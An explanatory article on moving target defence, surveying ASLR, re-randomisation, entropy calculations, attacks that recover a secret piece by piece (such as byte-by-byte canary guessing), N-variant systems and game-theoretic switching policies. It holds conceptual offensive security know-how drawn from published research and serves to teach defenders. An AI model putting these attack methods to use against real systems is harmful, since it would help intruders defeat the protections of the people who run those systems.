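# Why unpredictability may fail to stop an attacker who learns: moving target defence against adaptive reasoners

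## What a constantly changing system is meant to do

Moving target defence is a family of computer-security techniques that repeatedly change some property of a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. The property might be where a program keeps its data in memory, which address a machine has on a network, or which operating system runs a website. The system's configuration is the setting in use at a given moment. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, compare the idea to the shell game, in which the operator hides a pea under one of three cups and shuffles them until the player loses track of it.

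The idea gained official backing in the United States in 2009, when the federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) sorted 238 responses to its calls for ideas into five promising categories, one of which was moving target defence. NITRD summed it up as "attacks only work once if at all". The *moving target defense* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as controlling change across several dimensions of a system to raise attackers' uncertainty, shorten their window of opportunity and increase the effort their probing takes. Both descriptions state what the defence is meant to do, but it may not achieve these aims against an adaptive attacker, who watches the changes and revises the plan accordingly.

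### Why standing still helps the attacker

A defender has to find and fix every flaw in a system's hardware, operating system, device drivers and many applications, while an attacker often needs just one. In *Moving Target Techniques*, Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) attribute much of this imbalance to systems staying the same. Millions of machines may run identical copies of a popular program, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. Defensive software is static too, and attackers can get a copy and look for a way past it in private.

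Attackers also benefit from time, which Zhuang (2015) singled out in a doctoral dissertation as their asymmetric advantage. NITRD's *Cybersecurity Game-Change Research & Development Recommendations* (2010) complains that lasting vulnerabilities let attackers "lie in wait" and break in at their own pace. Defenders could reduce that time by patching faster, but patching is slow and complicated. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* that cloud companies often put off changes for fear of degrading their customers' service.

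Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014) divide an attack into five phases. The attacker finds a target (reconnaissance), collects details such as the exact version of its server software (access), builds something that exploits a flaw (development), delivers it (launch) and secures a lasting foothold (persistence). Development can happen without any contact with the target. On a static system, what the attacker learned in the first two phases stays accurate however long development takes. Moving target defence is mostly an attempt to make that information go out of date before launch.

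### What changes, when, and by what rule

Sengupta and colleagues describe any moving target defence using three components: the set of configurations it can switch between, a timing function that determines when it switches, and a movement rule that picks the next configuration.

Memory layout is the most familiar example of what can change. Under address space layout randomisation (ASLR), the operating system places the main regions of a program's memory at random addresses, so an attack that depends on a known address fails. The PaX project built the first version for Linux around 2000. The Linux kernel adopted it in 2005, Windows and Mac OS X followed in 2007, and phones have it too. It is debatable whether ASLR counts as a *moving* target, because the usual version picks a layout when the program starts and keeps it until the program stops. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*,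 Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight treat that as static diversity. They consider the defence to be moving when it re-randomises, replacing the current layout with a new random one while the service keeps running, or when periodic restarts achieve the same effect with more disruption.

A defender who changes network addresses must decide when to change them. One technique modifies the server that hands out IP addresses (the numbers by which machines find each other on a network) so that each address has a short lease, and the machine gets a new address when the lease runs out. This is meant to stop worms that spread by working through a list of addresses compiled in advance. The changes can come at fixed or variable intervals, or an event such as an intrusion alert can trigger them. Cho and colleagues point out that if the interval is too long, the attacker has time to scan the system and get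 in, but if it is too short, the defender wastes resources and disrupts legitimate users even when nobody is attacking. Event triggers use fewer resources but, as Evans and colleagues warn, a sophisticated attacker may find a way of probing that never sets off the trigger.

Okhravi and colleagues describe one design that keeps a pool of virtual web servers with different software, some on Windows and some on Linux, and sends each incoming request to one of them at random. The defender's policy is the rule for choosing a server, including the probabilities it uses. The draw is the server picked for a given request. Sengupta and colleagues hold that the policy has to involve chance, because an attacker with enough time will learn a deterministic one.

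Cho and colleagues report a survey in which Farris and Cybenko drew on 120 cyber-defence experts to compare 39 moving target defence techniques on cost and effectiveness. Randomising memory layouts or instruction sets came out best, and randomising networks came out worst. But the survey measured effectiveness only by how much extra work a technique makes for the attacker, and a clever attacker tries to avoid that work.

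### What the attacker may know

The distinction between policy and draw comes from a much older one in cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher, the second of which was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. In its modern form, as given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Petitcolas adds that, more generally, any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

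In moving target defence, the principle means assuming that the attacker knows the full set of configurations, the timing rule and the probabilities, but not the outcome of each random draw. In 2010, NITRD similarly called for open methods that do not rely on obscurity.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* made the assumption precise by supposing that the enemy knows every transformation the cipher can apply and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon answered the objection that real enemies often know less by calling the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and added that it comes true over time because no system stays hidden from the enemy forever. Shannon compared this to game theory, where the opponent is also assumed to have found out one's strategy. Under this assumption, a cipher with only one possible key has no secrecy.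 The same is true of a website that switches between Linux and Windows every hour on the hour, because anyone who knows the policy knows which system is running at any time.

Entropy puts a number on what remains hidden. In NIST's *Entropy* entry it is the amount of uncertainty an attacker faces in determining the value of a secret, usually in bits. If the possible configurations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

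H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When all configurations are equally likely, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so N bits means 2^N possibilities and a single blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2^N. According to Okhravi and colleagues, standard 64-bit Linux in 2014 gave a program's shared libraries 28 bits of entropy, or about 268 million possible positions. The heap, where a program stores data it creates as it runs, had 13 bits, or 8,192 positions.

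Unpredictability depends as much on the probability of each configuration as on the number of configurations. A defender who chooses among three operating systems with equal probability has about 1.58 bits of entropy. If the defender picks one system 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, entropy falls to about 0.57 bits, and an attacker who always guesses the most likely system is right 90% of the time.

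Okhravi and colleagues caution that even a high entropy figure can be misleading. Suppose a defender moves a vulnerable application around a varied set of platforms. An attacker who wants to keep the service down must break every platform, so the variety helps the defender. But an attacker who needs only a moment of control, say to trigger physical equipment, can succeed on any one of them. Adding platforms therefore increases the entropy but makes this attacker's job easier.

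Entropy also describes the attacker's uncertainty before any probing. A probe is an action taken to learn about the current configuration, such as a request that tests which version of a program a server runs. A leak is any observable output that reveals part of the configuration. Ordinary features can cause leaks, and Okhravi and colleagues give the example of a network that keeps changing its IP addresses while the domain name service, which turns names into current addresses, still answers queries from everyone, possibly including the attacker.

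Shannon proved that, for a cipher with a fixed key, the enemy's average uncertainty about the key never increases as the enemy intercepts more text. In those terms, re-randomisation is meant to raise the uncertainty again by discarding the old key.

### The chain of reasoning

Moving target defence assumes that an attacker needs to know a system's current configuration and takes time to learn it. Changing the configuration is meant to make that knowledge out of date before the attacker can use it, so that the attack takes more effort.

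Evans and colleagues lay this out on a timeline. They assume a service with at least one flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not, which is the situation these defences are designed for. The defender runs the service under a random key. The attacker probes the service, works out enough of the key to build an exploit, and launches it. The exploit then needs a little more time to take effect. The attack succeeds if the key stays the same throughout, but if the defender changes it at any point before the exploit takes effect, what the attacker has learned applies to a key the service no longer uses.

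Whether the defence works depends largely on how the time between changes compares with the time an attack takes. Suppose an attacker needs 50 minutes from first probe to finished attack, and the system changes every hour. An attacker who starts just after a change finishes with ten minutes to spare. If the system changes every half hour, the same attacker never finishes. But if the attacker automates the work and cuts the time to five minutes, changing every half hour no longer stops the attack either. The last step in the argument also assumes that starting again takes a lot of work. It may for a person working by hand, but it could take very little for a program that rebuilds the attack from fresh observations.

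Kerckhoffs was already answering a version of this argument in 1883. Some authorities told him that a military cipher did not have to be unbreakable. Wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break would be good enough, and the freedom to change keys at will would make up for its weakness. Kerckhoffs found this plausible at first sight but wrong. Some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message under the same key. Kerckhoffs did consider changeable keys essential and included them in his third requirement. But he thought relying on them to excuse a weak cipher was "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, because nobody could count on being able to change keys through all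 the upsets of a long campaign.

An attacker who learns can break the chain in four places.

One way an attacker can defeat a moving target defence is to predict its changes. If the configurations follow a fixed schedule, or a random-looking sequence that the attacker can reproduce, the attacker can work out the next configuration from past ones, and what they have learned does not go out of date.

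An attacker can also let the system move and check its current state just before acting. In Okhravi and colleagues' example, an application migrates among Linux, Windows and Mac machines. The attacker has an exploit that works only on Windows, so they wait until the application reaches the Windows machine.

The attacker can also exploit invariants, the properties that stay the same when the configuration changes. Every defence of this kind has some, if only because legitimate users still need the service to work. Evans and colleagues give the example of a web server whose memory layout and instruction set the defender has randomised. An attacker who injects database commands through a badly written web form does not depend on either, so re-randomising them more often does not help against this attack.

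Finally, even when the relevant property does vary, the attacker can look for an action that works under every configuration. Evans and colleagues describe attacks that succeed for a whole set of keys at once, and the larger the set, the less the attacker has to guess. Against the migrating application, the attacker would need an exploit for each of the three operating systems. These take more work to prepare, but the attacker no longer has to know which system is running.

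This list leaves out plain guessing because it requires no learning, and constant re-randomisation at most doubles the expected time guessing takes. Evans and colleagues conclude that moving target defence often helps much less than one would expect. They think it is most promising when an attacker has to gather the secret piece by piece over a long series of probes, because each change then undoes the attacker's progress.

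### Moving a weakness, hiding it and removing it

Moving target defence is easy to confuse with setting up decoys or fixing flaws. Suppose a company's file server has a flaw in its login page. Giving the server a new address every hour would be moving target defence. The company could instead keep the address and set up twenty fake servers as decoys that look just like the real one, or it could fix the login page.

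Fixing the page is hardening, which means removing or closing a weakness. Even complete knowledge of the old flaw no longer helps an attacker. The new address and the fake servers leave the flaw where it was and change only what the attacker believes or can find. Cho and colleagues describe the difference as philosophical, in that conventional security tries to eliminate vulnerabilities, while moving target defence starts from the premise that nobody can build a perfectly secure system.

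The fake servers are decoys. A decoy host or service is also called a honeypot. Cho and colleagues note that many surveys of moving target defence treat deception as a branch of it, while deception researchers claim moving target defence as a branch of their own field. Cho and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the defender gives the attacker false information. A decoy does this, whereas changing a server's address only makes true information out of date. The two can overlap, for instance when a defender keeps changing which decoys are deployed.

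They also fail in different ways. A moving server is exposed when the attacker finds its current address, and a decoy stops working when the attacker can tell it from the real thing. Unlike movement alone, a decoy can also raise the alarm, since legitimate users have no reason to touch it. A result for one approach is therefore weak evidence about the others, and experiments on AI attackers have to distinguish hardening from deception. In practice, defenders combine them. Sengupta and colleagues describe a scheme for protecting file-transfer servers in which the defender reroutes a suspected attacker to a honeypot, keeps the connection looking unchanged, watches what the attacker tries, and then hardens the real service against it.

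## How much each change costs an attacker who searches

Probing a service improves an attacker's chance of working out its random key, and changing the key is supposed to lower that chance again. Whether it does depends on how the attacker uses the key. Evans and colleagues divide attacks into five classes and examine what re-randomisation adds against each, compared with keeping the same random key.

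| Attack class | What the attacker does | What re-randomisation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a flaw that works the same way under every key | Nothing, because the attack never needed the key |
| Deputy | Gets the program itself to apply the key to the attack | Nothing, because the program always applies the current key |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses until a key works, or builds attacks that each cover many keys | At most a doubling of the expected time |
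| Probing | Learns enough from one successful probe, then attacks | Protection only if the key changes between the probe and the attack |
| Incremental | Collects the key piece by piece over many probes | Possibly a great deal, because each change wipes out partial progress |

Many randomised programs carry both their key and the code that applies it, because they have to convert data back and forth as they run. One such defence scrambles the memory addresses a program stores and unscrambles each one when the program needs it. In a deputy attack, the attacker passes data through that code and gets the right result without learning the key. A related attack changes only the last part of a stored address, which leaves the random part correct.

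Nguyen-Tuong, Wang and colleagues had already concluded in *On the Effectiveness of Metamorphic Shield* (2010) that periodic re-randomisation has limited benefit except in special cases, such as attacks that try to leak information. Nguyen-Tuong and Knight worked on both studies, so this isn't independent confirmation, but the argument is mostly arithmetic and anyone can check it.

### Guessing the whole key

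Suppose there are K = 2^N equally likely keys and the attacker can test one per try. If the key never changes, the attacker can work through a list of all K keys without repeating a guess. The right key is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the search takes (K + 1)/2 tries on average.

Now suppose the defender draws a new key after every try. There is no longer any point in crossing off failed guesses, because a key that was wrong a moment ago may be right now. Every try succeeds with probability 1/K. If E is the expected number of tries, the attacker always makes one try and, with probability 1 − 1/K, is then back at the start:

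E = 1 + (1 − 1/K) × E, which gives E = K.

Dividing K by (K + 1)/2 gives 2K/(K + 1), which is always just under 2. Re-randomisation makes the attacker's list of failed guesses useless, but that list only saved half the work. A fixed key one bit longer would give the defender the same benefit.

A 16-bit key has 65,536 possible values, so the attacker needs about 32,769 tries on average if the key is fixed and 65,536 if it changes after every try. Evans and colleagues cite an attack on an Apache web server in which the part of the memory layout the attacker had to guess had 16 bits of entropy. The attack took 216 seconds on average, and constant re-randomisation would have increased that to about seven minutes. Going from 16 bits to the 28 bits that 64-bit Linux gave shared libraries in 2014 would multiply the original 216 seconds by 4,096, to about ten days at the same speed.

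The defender gets almost all of the doubling even from fairly slow key changes. If the defender draws a new key every m tries, the attacker needs K − (m − 1)/2 tries on average. For a 16-bit key changed every 1,000 tries, that is about 65,037 tries, less than 1% below the maximum, so changing the key more often would add almost nothing.

The attacker doesn't have to notice the changes. Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games*, study a host that moves among N network addresses at random times. They point out that an attacker can try the addresses in a fixed order, then start again. That way the attacker never tries the same address twice between moves, no matter when the moves happen.

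A search against a fixed 16-bit key always ends within 65,536 tries, but a search against a constantly changing key has a 37% chance of continuing past that point, which the averages don't show. Wrong guesses tend to crash the process that handles them, so a longer search gives the defender more crashes to notice. This helps only if somebody is watching and can respond within minutes.

An attacker can also shrink the search. If one attempt works for any of 128 neighbouring memory positions, the search loses up to 7 bits of entropy. A 16-bit search then becomes a 9-bit one, which takes about 257 tries against a fixed key and 512 against a changing one. Some attacks on web browsers fill so much of memory with copies of the attacker's data that a random jump will probably land on one. According to Evans and colleagues, these attacks often succeed on the first attempt, before the defender can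 change anything.

### Learning the key in pieces

An attacker who can confirm part of the key before knowing the rest needs far fewer probes. Evans and colleagues give the example of a four-byte key, which has 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. An attacker who can check the first byte alone, then the second, and so on, searches only 256 values for each byte, which takes 128.5 probes on average. Finding a fixed key therefore takes 514 probes on average and 1,024 at most.

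Now let the defender draw a new key every m probes, and suppose the attacker starts again from the first byte each time. The attacker succeeds if all four searches finish before the key changes. To count the keys for which this happens, mark the four probes on which the attacker finds a byte. The gaps between the marks show how many guesses each byte took, and since the attacker tries values in a fixed order, they determine the key. Every choice of four probes out of m therefore corresponds to exactly one key. (This works for m up to 256, because no byte can then need more guesses than there are values.) The number of such choices is written C(m,4). All 256^4 keys are equally likely, so the chance of success before the key changes is

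P(m) = C(m,4) / 256^4.

When m is 4, the attacker has to guess right four times in a row, and the chance of that, P(m), is about 1 in 4.3 billion. When m is 100, there are 3,921,225 ways to place the marks, and the chance rises to about 9 in 10,000. Each new key gives the attacker another independent chance, so the average number of probes needed is roughly m divided by P(m).

| New key every | Chance of success per key | Average probes needed | Time at 24 probes a second |
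|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain | 514 | 21 seconds |
| 100 probes | 9.1 in 10,000 | 110,000 | 1.3 hours |
| 50 probes | 5.4 in 100,000 | 930,000 | 11 hours |
| 25 probes | 2.9 in a million | 8.5 million | 4 days |
| 4 probes | 2.3 in 10 billion | 17 billion | 23 years |

The speed of 24 probes a second is about what Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005) reached in a laboratory attack in *Where's the FEEB?*. The figure of 23 years overstates the delay, though. If one message can test a whole key, an attacker facing a new key every four probes would do better to guess all four bytes at once rather than byte by byte. This takes 4.3 billion tries on average, or about six years. At best, then, re-randomisation forces the attacker back to brute force, which in this example still makes the attack more than eight million times longer.

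Evans and colleagues call re-randomisation ineffective when the key changes only every 50 or 100 probes, because the attacker's chance of success quickly passes 90%. With a new key every 100 probes, reaching 90% takes about 250,000 probes, or roughly three hours at the speed above. Their verdict seems a bit harsh. Three hours is poor protection for a server that nobody monitors, but most of those probes would crash a process, and an administrator might well notice some twenty crashes a second.

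Here, each time the defender halves the interval between changes, the attacker needs about eight times as many probes. In general, if the key has b pieces, halving the interval multiplies the number of probes by about 2^(b−1). If the attacker must guess the whole key at once, b is 1 and the multiplier is 1, so faster changes do almost nothing against brute force.

The benefit of re-randomisation also depends on whether partial knowledge is useful. It is greatest when the attacker has to learn the key in steps and can do nothing with it until it is complete. Suppose an attacker could do damage after learning two of the four bytes. This would take 257 probes on average against a fixed key, and about 1,300 with a new key every 100 probes. Re-randomisation then makes the attack only about five times as long, compared with more than 200 times as long when the attacker needs all four bytes.

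Sovarel and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on instruction-set randomisation, which scrambles a program's machine instructions with a secret key. If an attacker inserts code without knowing the key, the processor unscrambles it into nonsense, and the program usually crashes. A correct guess at one or two bytes of the key visibly changed the server's behaviour, so the attack could confirm the key in small pieces. The slower of their two methods succeeded in all 100 trials. It took just over six minutes and about 8,600 attempts to recover 100 bytes of the key, enough to infect a server with a self-spreading program. The faster method took under two minutes but needed a rarer kind of flaw.

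Their attacker needed fewer attempts per byte as it recovered more of the key, because known bytes made the next ones easier to test. The average was nearly 2,000 attempts per byte when recovering two bytes, but 25 for a key of 4,096 bytes. Evans and colleagues assume in their model that every piece takes the same effort to recover. When the first pieces take the most effort, as they did here, changing the key sets the attacker back more than the model predicts. The first two bytes took 138 seconds on average, so a new key every two minutes would usually have interrupted the slower attack before it got past them.

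The experiment did favour the attacker in other ways. Sovarel and colleagues wrote the vulnerable server themselves and switched off address randomisation. They also had to modify RISE, the defence they were attacking, because it kept the attacker from accumulating guesses about a single key. This type of server starts a new process for each request, and under RISE each process generated its own key for memory that the server had not yet used. Unmodified RISE therefore re-randomised often enough to defeat the attack, apparently as a side effect of its design.

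A defender could deliberately change the key after every crash. Each wrong guess would then erase all the attacker's progress, so the attacker would need an unbroken run of correct guesses. Legitimate users would see few changes when crashes are rare. But Sovarel and colleagues warn that if each change requires a server restart, an attacker can keep the server offline by crashing it repeatedly.

A canary is a secret value that a program places in memory beside data an attacker might overrun, and the program stops if the value has changed. An eight-byte canary has 2^64 possible values, far too many to guess. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack on services that restart after a crash. A 2016 summary of the paper explains that the attack finds the canary one byte at a time by checking which guesses don't crash the server. This takes at most 2,048 probes. Marco's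 *Cyber-security protection techniques to mitigate memory errors exploitation* proposes RenewSSP, which gives each new process a fresh canary, and reports that it eliminates the byte-by-byte attack, works with existing software and has negligible overhead. RenewSSP is probably the best example of re-randomisation working against a searching attacker, since the secret changes before the attacker can use even one confirmed byte.

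Defenders can also stop the attacker from confirming pieces of the key, without having to change it. Sovarel and colleagues suggest scrambling instructions with a modern block cipher such as AES, so that working out one scrambled instruction doesn't reveal part of the key, but they worry that this would make programs too slow. They also note that their attack relies on the very short instructions of Intel-type processors. Where every instruction is at least 32 bits long, the smallest piece an attacker could test would probably be too big to guess.

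### Making the attacker solve everything at once

Evans and colleagues propose combining several randomisations so that the attacker must defeat them all at once. The number of possibilities to search is then the product of the numbers for each randomisation, but only their sum if the attacker can defeat them one at a time.

Their example combines address randomisation, which has 24 bits of entropy, with instruction-set randomisation, which the attacker can break one byte at a time. Separately, these would take about 8 million tries for the address and a few hundred more for a four-byte instruction key. When they are combined, a wrong address crashes the server whatever key byte the attacker tries, so a crash no longer shows which guess was wrong. The attacker has to find the address and the first key byte together, a total of 32 bits, which takes about 2 billion tries on average. Once the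 attacker knows the address, the remaining key bytes take no more tries than before.

Even weak randomisations could add up to a large search if there are enough independent parts. Evans and colleagues mention a proposal to vary properties such as a virtual machine's word size and number of registers, each of which has only a few possible values. A defender can also stagger the changes. If four properties each change once an hour, fifteen minutes apart, no complete combination lasts longer than fifteen minutes.

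All of this depends on the attacker being unable to test the parts separately, which Evans and colleagues admit is hard to establish. In *Hacking Blind*, the attacker defeats the canary and the randomised memory addresses one after the other, finding the canary byte by byte and then reading a stored address in the same way. If each is eight bytes long, the two together take at most 4,096 probes. Some attacks also need only one of the combined secrets. For example, an attacker who reuses code already in the program doesn't need to insert any, so adding instruction-set randomisation to address randomisation doesn't make the attack harder. Combining defences carelessly can also create vulnerabilities that neither had alone.

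Maleki and colleagues quantify both effects with a defence's "security capacity", measured in bits. If the capacity is c, the attacker's chance of winning within 2^t steps is at most 1 in 2^(c−t), where a step is one turn in which the defender or the attacker may move. For a single host hopping among 1,024 addresses, with both sides moving equally often, the capacity is about 10 bits. The attacker's chance of finding the host within 32 steps is then at most 1 in 32. Maleki and colleagues consider the capacity from address hopping rather small, because a network has a limited number of spare addresses.

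The defender does much better if the attacker has to know the locations of several hosts at once. With four such hosts among the same 1,024 addresses, their formula gives a capacity of at least 32 bits, so even a million steps would give the attacker a chance of only about 1 in 4,000. Each host is as easy to find as before, but the defender may move one of the first three while the attacker looks for the fourth.

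Maleki and colleagues also prove a theorem about layered defences in which the attacker can work on one layer only while holding a winning position in the layer before it. The total capacity is the sum of the layers' capacities, minus a correction that grows if the later layers rarely dislodge the attacker. Because capacity is measured in bits, adding capacities multiplies the difficulty. The theorem formalises what Evans and colleagues say about combining defences, and it has the same weakness, because a real attacker may be able to keep what they learned from one layer after losing their place in it.

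### Running different copies side by side

The other remedy, which needs no secrets, is to run two or more differing copies of a program at once, send each the same input, and stop them if their behaviour diverges (Cox, Evans and colleagues, *N-Variant Systems*, 2006).

The simplest design runs two copies of a server. Every valid memory address begins with 0 in one copy and with 1 in the other. Ordinary requests don't depend on memory addresses, so both copies handle them identically. But an attack that supplies a specific address can be valid in only one copy. The other copy crashes, and a monitor shuts both down before the attack can affect anything outside them. The attack fails even if the attacker knows the whole arrangement, because no address begins with both 0 and 1. This defence needs only one bit, which can be public, whereas the Apache attack overcame 16 secret bits in less than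 four minutes.

With nothing to guess, brute force, probing and incremental attacks become pointless. Circumvention and deputy attacks remain possible. Each design protects only against attacks that depend on the property it varies. The two-address design, for example, doesn't stop an attack that depends only on the distance between two items in memory, because that distance is the same in both copies. To cover several properties, the defender needs, for each property, a pair of copies that differ only in that property. The general method of Cox and colleagues uses n + 1 copies for n properties.

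The copies have to differ in a controlled way. In an older approach, N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes, but experiments showed that they sometimes make the same ones. Cox and colleagues instead generate the copies automatically from one program, so they know exactly how the copies differ and which attacks must make them behave differently. Their argument also requires the copies to behave the same way on all normal inputs. For real software, they could support this only with informal reasoning and checks whenever a copy called the operating system.

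The main drawback is that the defender does the work twice. Running two copies with separate addresses cut throughput by 48% on a heavily loaded web server and increased response time by about 18% on a lightly loaded one. False alarms are another problem. Two healthy copies can diverge because their threads run in a different order or a signal reaches them at slightly different moments. A detected attack also still interrupts the service, though Cox and colleagues count that as a success because an outage is better than a stolen database.

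Some designs use differing copies and replace them regularly. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) tests a prototype that protects a wiki and refreshes half of the servers used in every request. Throughput fell by 65% when the prototype was set to resist attack for 108 seconds, and by 83% when it was set to resist for 12 days. The longer setting increased resistance almost 10,000-fold while reducing throughput by a further 18 percentage points, but it would leave a site with about a sixth of its capacity.

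Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) report in *Divide and Conquer* that running multiple variants of a program has seen little to no real-world adoption, almost twenty years after the first design. The overhead still rises in proportion to the number of variants, many systems need the program's full source code, and even the best systems can't reliably prevent false alarms. They propose running several variants only for the riskiest parts of a program, such as the code that handles user input, and a single variant for the rest. Their prototype has to bring the variants back into the same state each time it returns to a risky part, and if that happens often, the extra work can quickly outweigh the work saved.

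## Predicting the next change: fixed schedules, random draws and timing

An attacker who can predict the next configuration doesn't have to search for it. Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that the attacker already knows the defender's policy, so the defender needs a policy that works anyway. The minimax argument from game theory is a standard way to find one. The defender assumes that the attacker will respond in the most damaging way, and chooses the probabilities that minimise that damage.

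### Knowing the odds but not the draw

Suppose a company can run its website on either Linux or Windows and chooses between them at random each day. A break-in costs the company $3,000 if the site is running on Linux and $1,000 if it is running on Windows. The attacker can use one exploit a day and must choose it before learning which platform is running.

If the company runs Linux with probability p, the Linux exploit does an average of $3,000 × p of damage a day and the Windows exploit does $1,000 × (1 − p). An attacker who knows p picks whichever exploit does more damage on average. The company does best by making the two averages equal, which happens when p is 1/4. Either exploit then does an average of $750 of damage a day, so knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker choose. Past draws don't help either, because each day's draw is independent of the others.

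The company can't get its average loss below $750, because an attacker who uses the Linux exploit a quarter of the time does that much damage on average whichever platform is running. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the lowest average loss the defender can guarantee always equals the highest average damage the attacker can guarantee, when one side's loss is the other's gain and both have a finite number of options.

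The company still has to choose the right probabilities. Tossing a fair coin would add entropy, but the attacker would then always use the Linux exploit and do $1,500 of damage a day. The attacker also must not be able to predict a draw from earlier draws, as attackers have done with real secrets by guessing them from earlier secrets.

A defender who doesn't know how much damage each attack would do can try to learn the right policy from experience. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) studies this problem with an attacker who sees every past configuration. It cites a standard result that, when one side's loss is the other's gain, certain learning algorithms give the defender the minimax value on average in the long run.

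The guarantee no longer holds when switching configurations costs money. The natural benchmark is then what the best single configuration would have earned, allowing for how the attacker would have responded to it. No algorithm can guarantee that the defender's average shortfall per round from this benchmark approaches zero if the attacker uses past observations.

Switching takes resources, so the defender is also tempted to keep the current configuration, which makes the next one easier to predict. Suppose a defender with two platforms has an 80% chance of keeping the current one each day. Each platform is still used half the time in the long run, but an attacker who sees today's platform can guess tomorrow's with 80% accuracy.

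Even a perfect minimax policy limits only the average damage. If four platforms are equally likely and an attacker has an exploit for one of them, the attack succeeds in 25% of rounds on average. An attacker who needs to get in only once, for instance to copy a customer database, has a 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%, chance of doing so within ten rounds. If the attack requires three successful rounds in a row, that chance falls to about 10%.

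More exploits improve these odds quickly. With exploits for two of the four platforms, the attacker has a 51% chance of three successes in a row within ten rounds. An attacker with exploits for all four succeeds every time without needing to predict anything.

### Attackers that evolve against a schedule

Building exploits takes time, so an attacker who can foresee which platforms will run can choose the right exploits to build first. Winterrose and Carter (2014) simulated this choice in *Strategic Evolution of Adversaries Against Temporal Platform Diversity Active Cyber Defenses*. In each of 365 rounds, the defender ran one of two operating systems. The attacker saw which one and put one round's work into an exploit for one of the two. An exploit took about 100 rounds of work, though the attacker didn't know this in advance. A finished exploit succeeded whenever its operating system was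 running.

Winterrose and Carter generated the attackers with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. Each of 30 strategies was a set of rules with up to 16 internal states. The current state determined which exploit to work on, and the operating system the attacker saw determined the next state. After every strategy had played, the algorithm copied and recombined the more successful ones, with small random changes, to make the next generation. They ran the algorithm for 100 generations and repeated the process 100 times.

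One defender ran the first operating system for 182 rounds and the second for the remaining 183. The attackers soon learned to ignore the first system and build the exploit they would need for the second. Another defender also switched once, but chose the starting system at random. Attackers did nearly as well against this defender, because they learned to infer the other 364 rounds from the first. The schedule contained only one bit of entropy, which the first observation revealed. If the defender had chosen at random every round, the schedule would have contained 365 bits. Winterrose and Carter see the same weakness in address space layout randomisation, where a single observation can expose the entire layout.

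The attackers did worse against a defender who drew at random each round, and the study concludes that random policies suffer much less than predictable ones. But the attackers also did worse against a defender who alternated, which is perfectly predictable. Part of the gap came from the scoring, which penalised strategies for changing state often.

The evolved attackers were also rather poor. They never learned to recognise when an exploit was finished, and kept working on the first one for about 182 rounds. Suppose an exploit takes 100 rounds to build. An attacker who builds only the exploit for the second half gets 183 successful rounds. One who builds an exploit for whatever is running, then immediately starts on the other, gets about 247 without predicting anything. Against fresh random draws, this attacker would still average about 215. In this game, collecting both exploits therefore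 produces more successful rounds than predicting the schedule, and random draws reduce that number only modestly.

The attackers also had a lot of practice, with 30 strategies playing 3,000 games over 100 generations against the same kind of defender. Real attackers could do this only if they had a copy of the defence to rehearse on, though Winterrose and Carter argue that reconnaissance before an attack can serve the same purpose.

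### Random draws or a diverse rotation

Two earlier studies disagreed about whether the defender should draw the next configuration at random. Colbaugh and Glass found random draws best for switching between spam filters, where each success counted separately. Carter, Okhravi and Riordan found a fixed rotation among dissimilar platforms best when the attacker had to stay in the system for some time.

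*Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) compared the two policies using evolving attackers, who earned nothing until they had succeeded in three consecutive rounds. The defender had five operating systems: four versions of Linux, plus FreeBSD, which is based on Unix. An exploit took about 25 rounds to build. It always worked on its own target, and worked on each other system with a probability equal to the two systems' code similarity. That similarity was 87% between the Linux versions Fedora and Gentoo, but under 4% between FreeBSD and any of the others.

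The random policy chose any system except the one already running. The diversity policy repeated Fedora, Debian (another Linux version) and FreeBSD in that order, so it was completely predictable. It still did better than the random policy in games of 75 rounds. The two were roughly level at 100 rounds, and the random policy did better at 125.

The attackers' choice of exploits explains the reversal. Under the rotation, every run of three rounds includes FreeBSD, so an attacker can hardly earn anything without an exploit for it. Under the random policy, a run of three rounds has a 45% chance of not including FreeBSD. Evolved attackers therefore put much of their effort into FreeBSD exploits against the rotation and mostly neglected them against the random policy. Attackers facing the random policy could earn rewards with two Linux exploits and some luck, and they began to do so after about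 40 rounds, compared with nearly 60 for those facing the rotation.

An attacker needs only three exploits to defeat the fixed rotation, and can finish them in about 75 rounds. After that, the attacker succeeds every time. Against random draws, the same attacker still can't tell which systems are coming next.

A predictable policy can therefore be the better choice if it forces the attacker to do more work before gaining anything. The defender is betting that the attacker will give up or be caught before finishing that work. Winterrose and colleagues recommend diversity for short engagements, but a defender will rarely know how long the attacker has been at work if the exploits go undetected.

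### When to reset

A defender also has to decide when to make a change. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) treat this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but players find out what the other has done only when they move themselves. Each player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the cost of moving.

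Suppose the defender resets a server every 10 hours. An attacker who takes over the server and learns when it was last reset knows the time of every later reset. By retaking the server just after each reset, the attacker controls it almost all the time.

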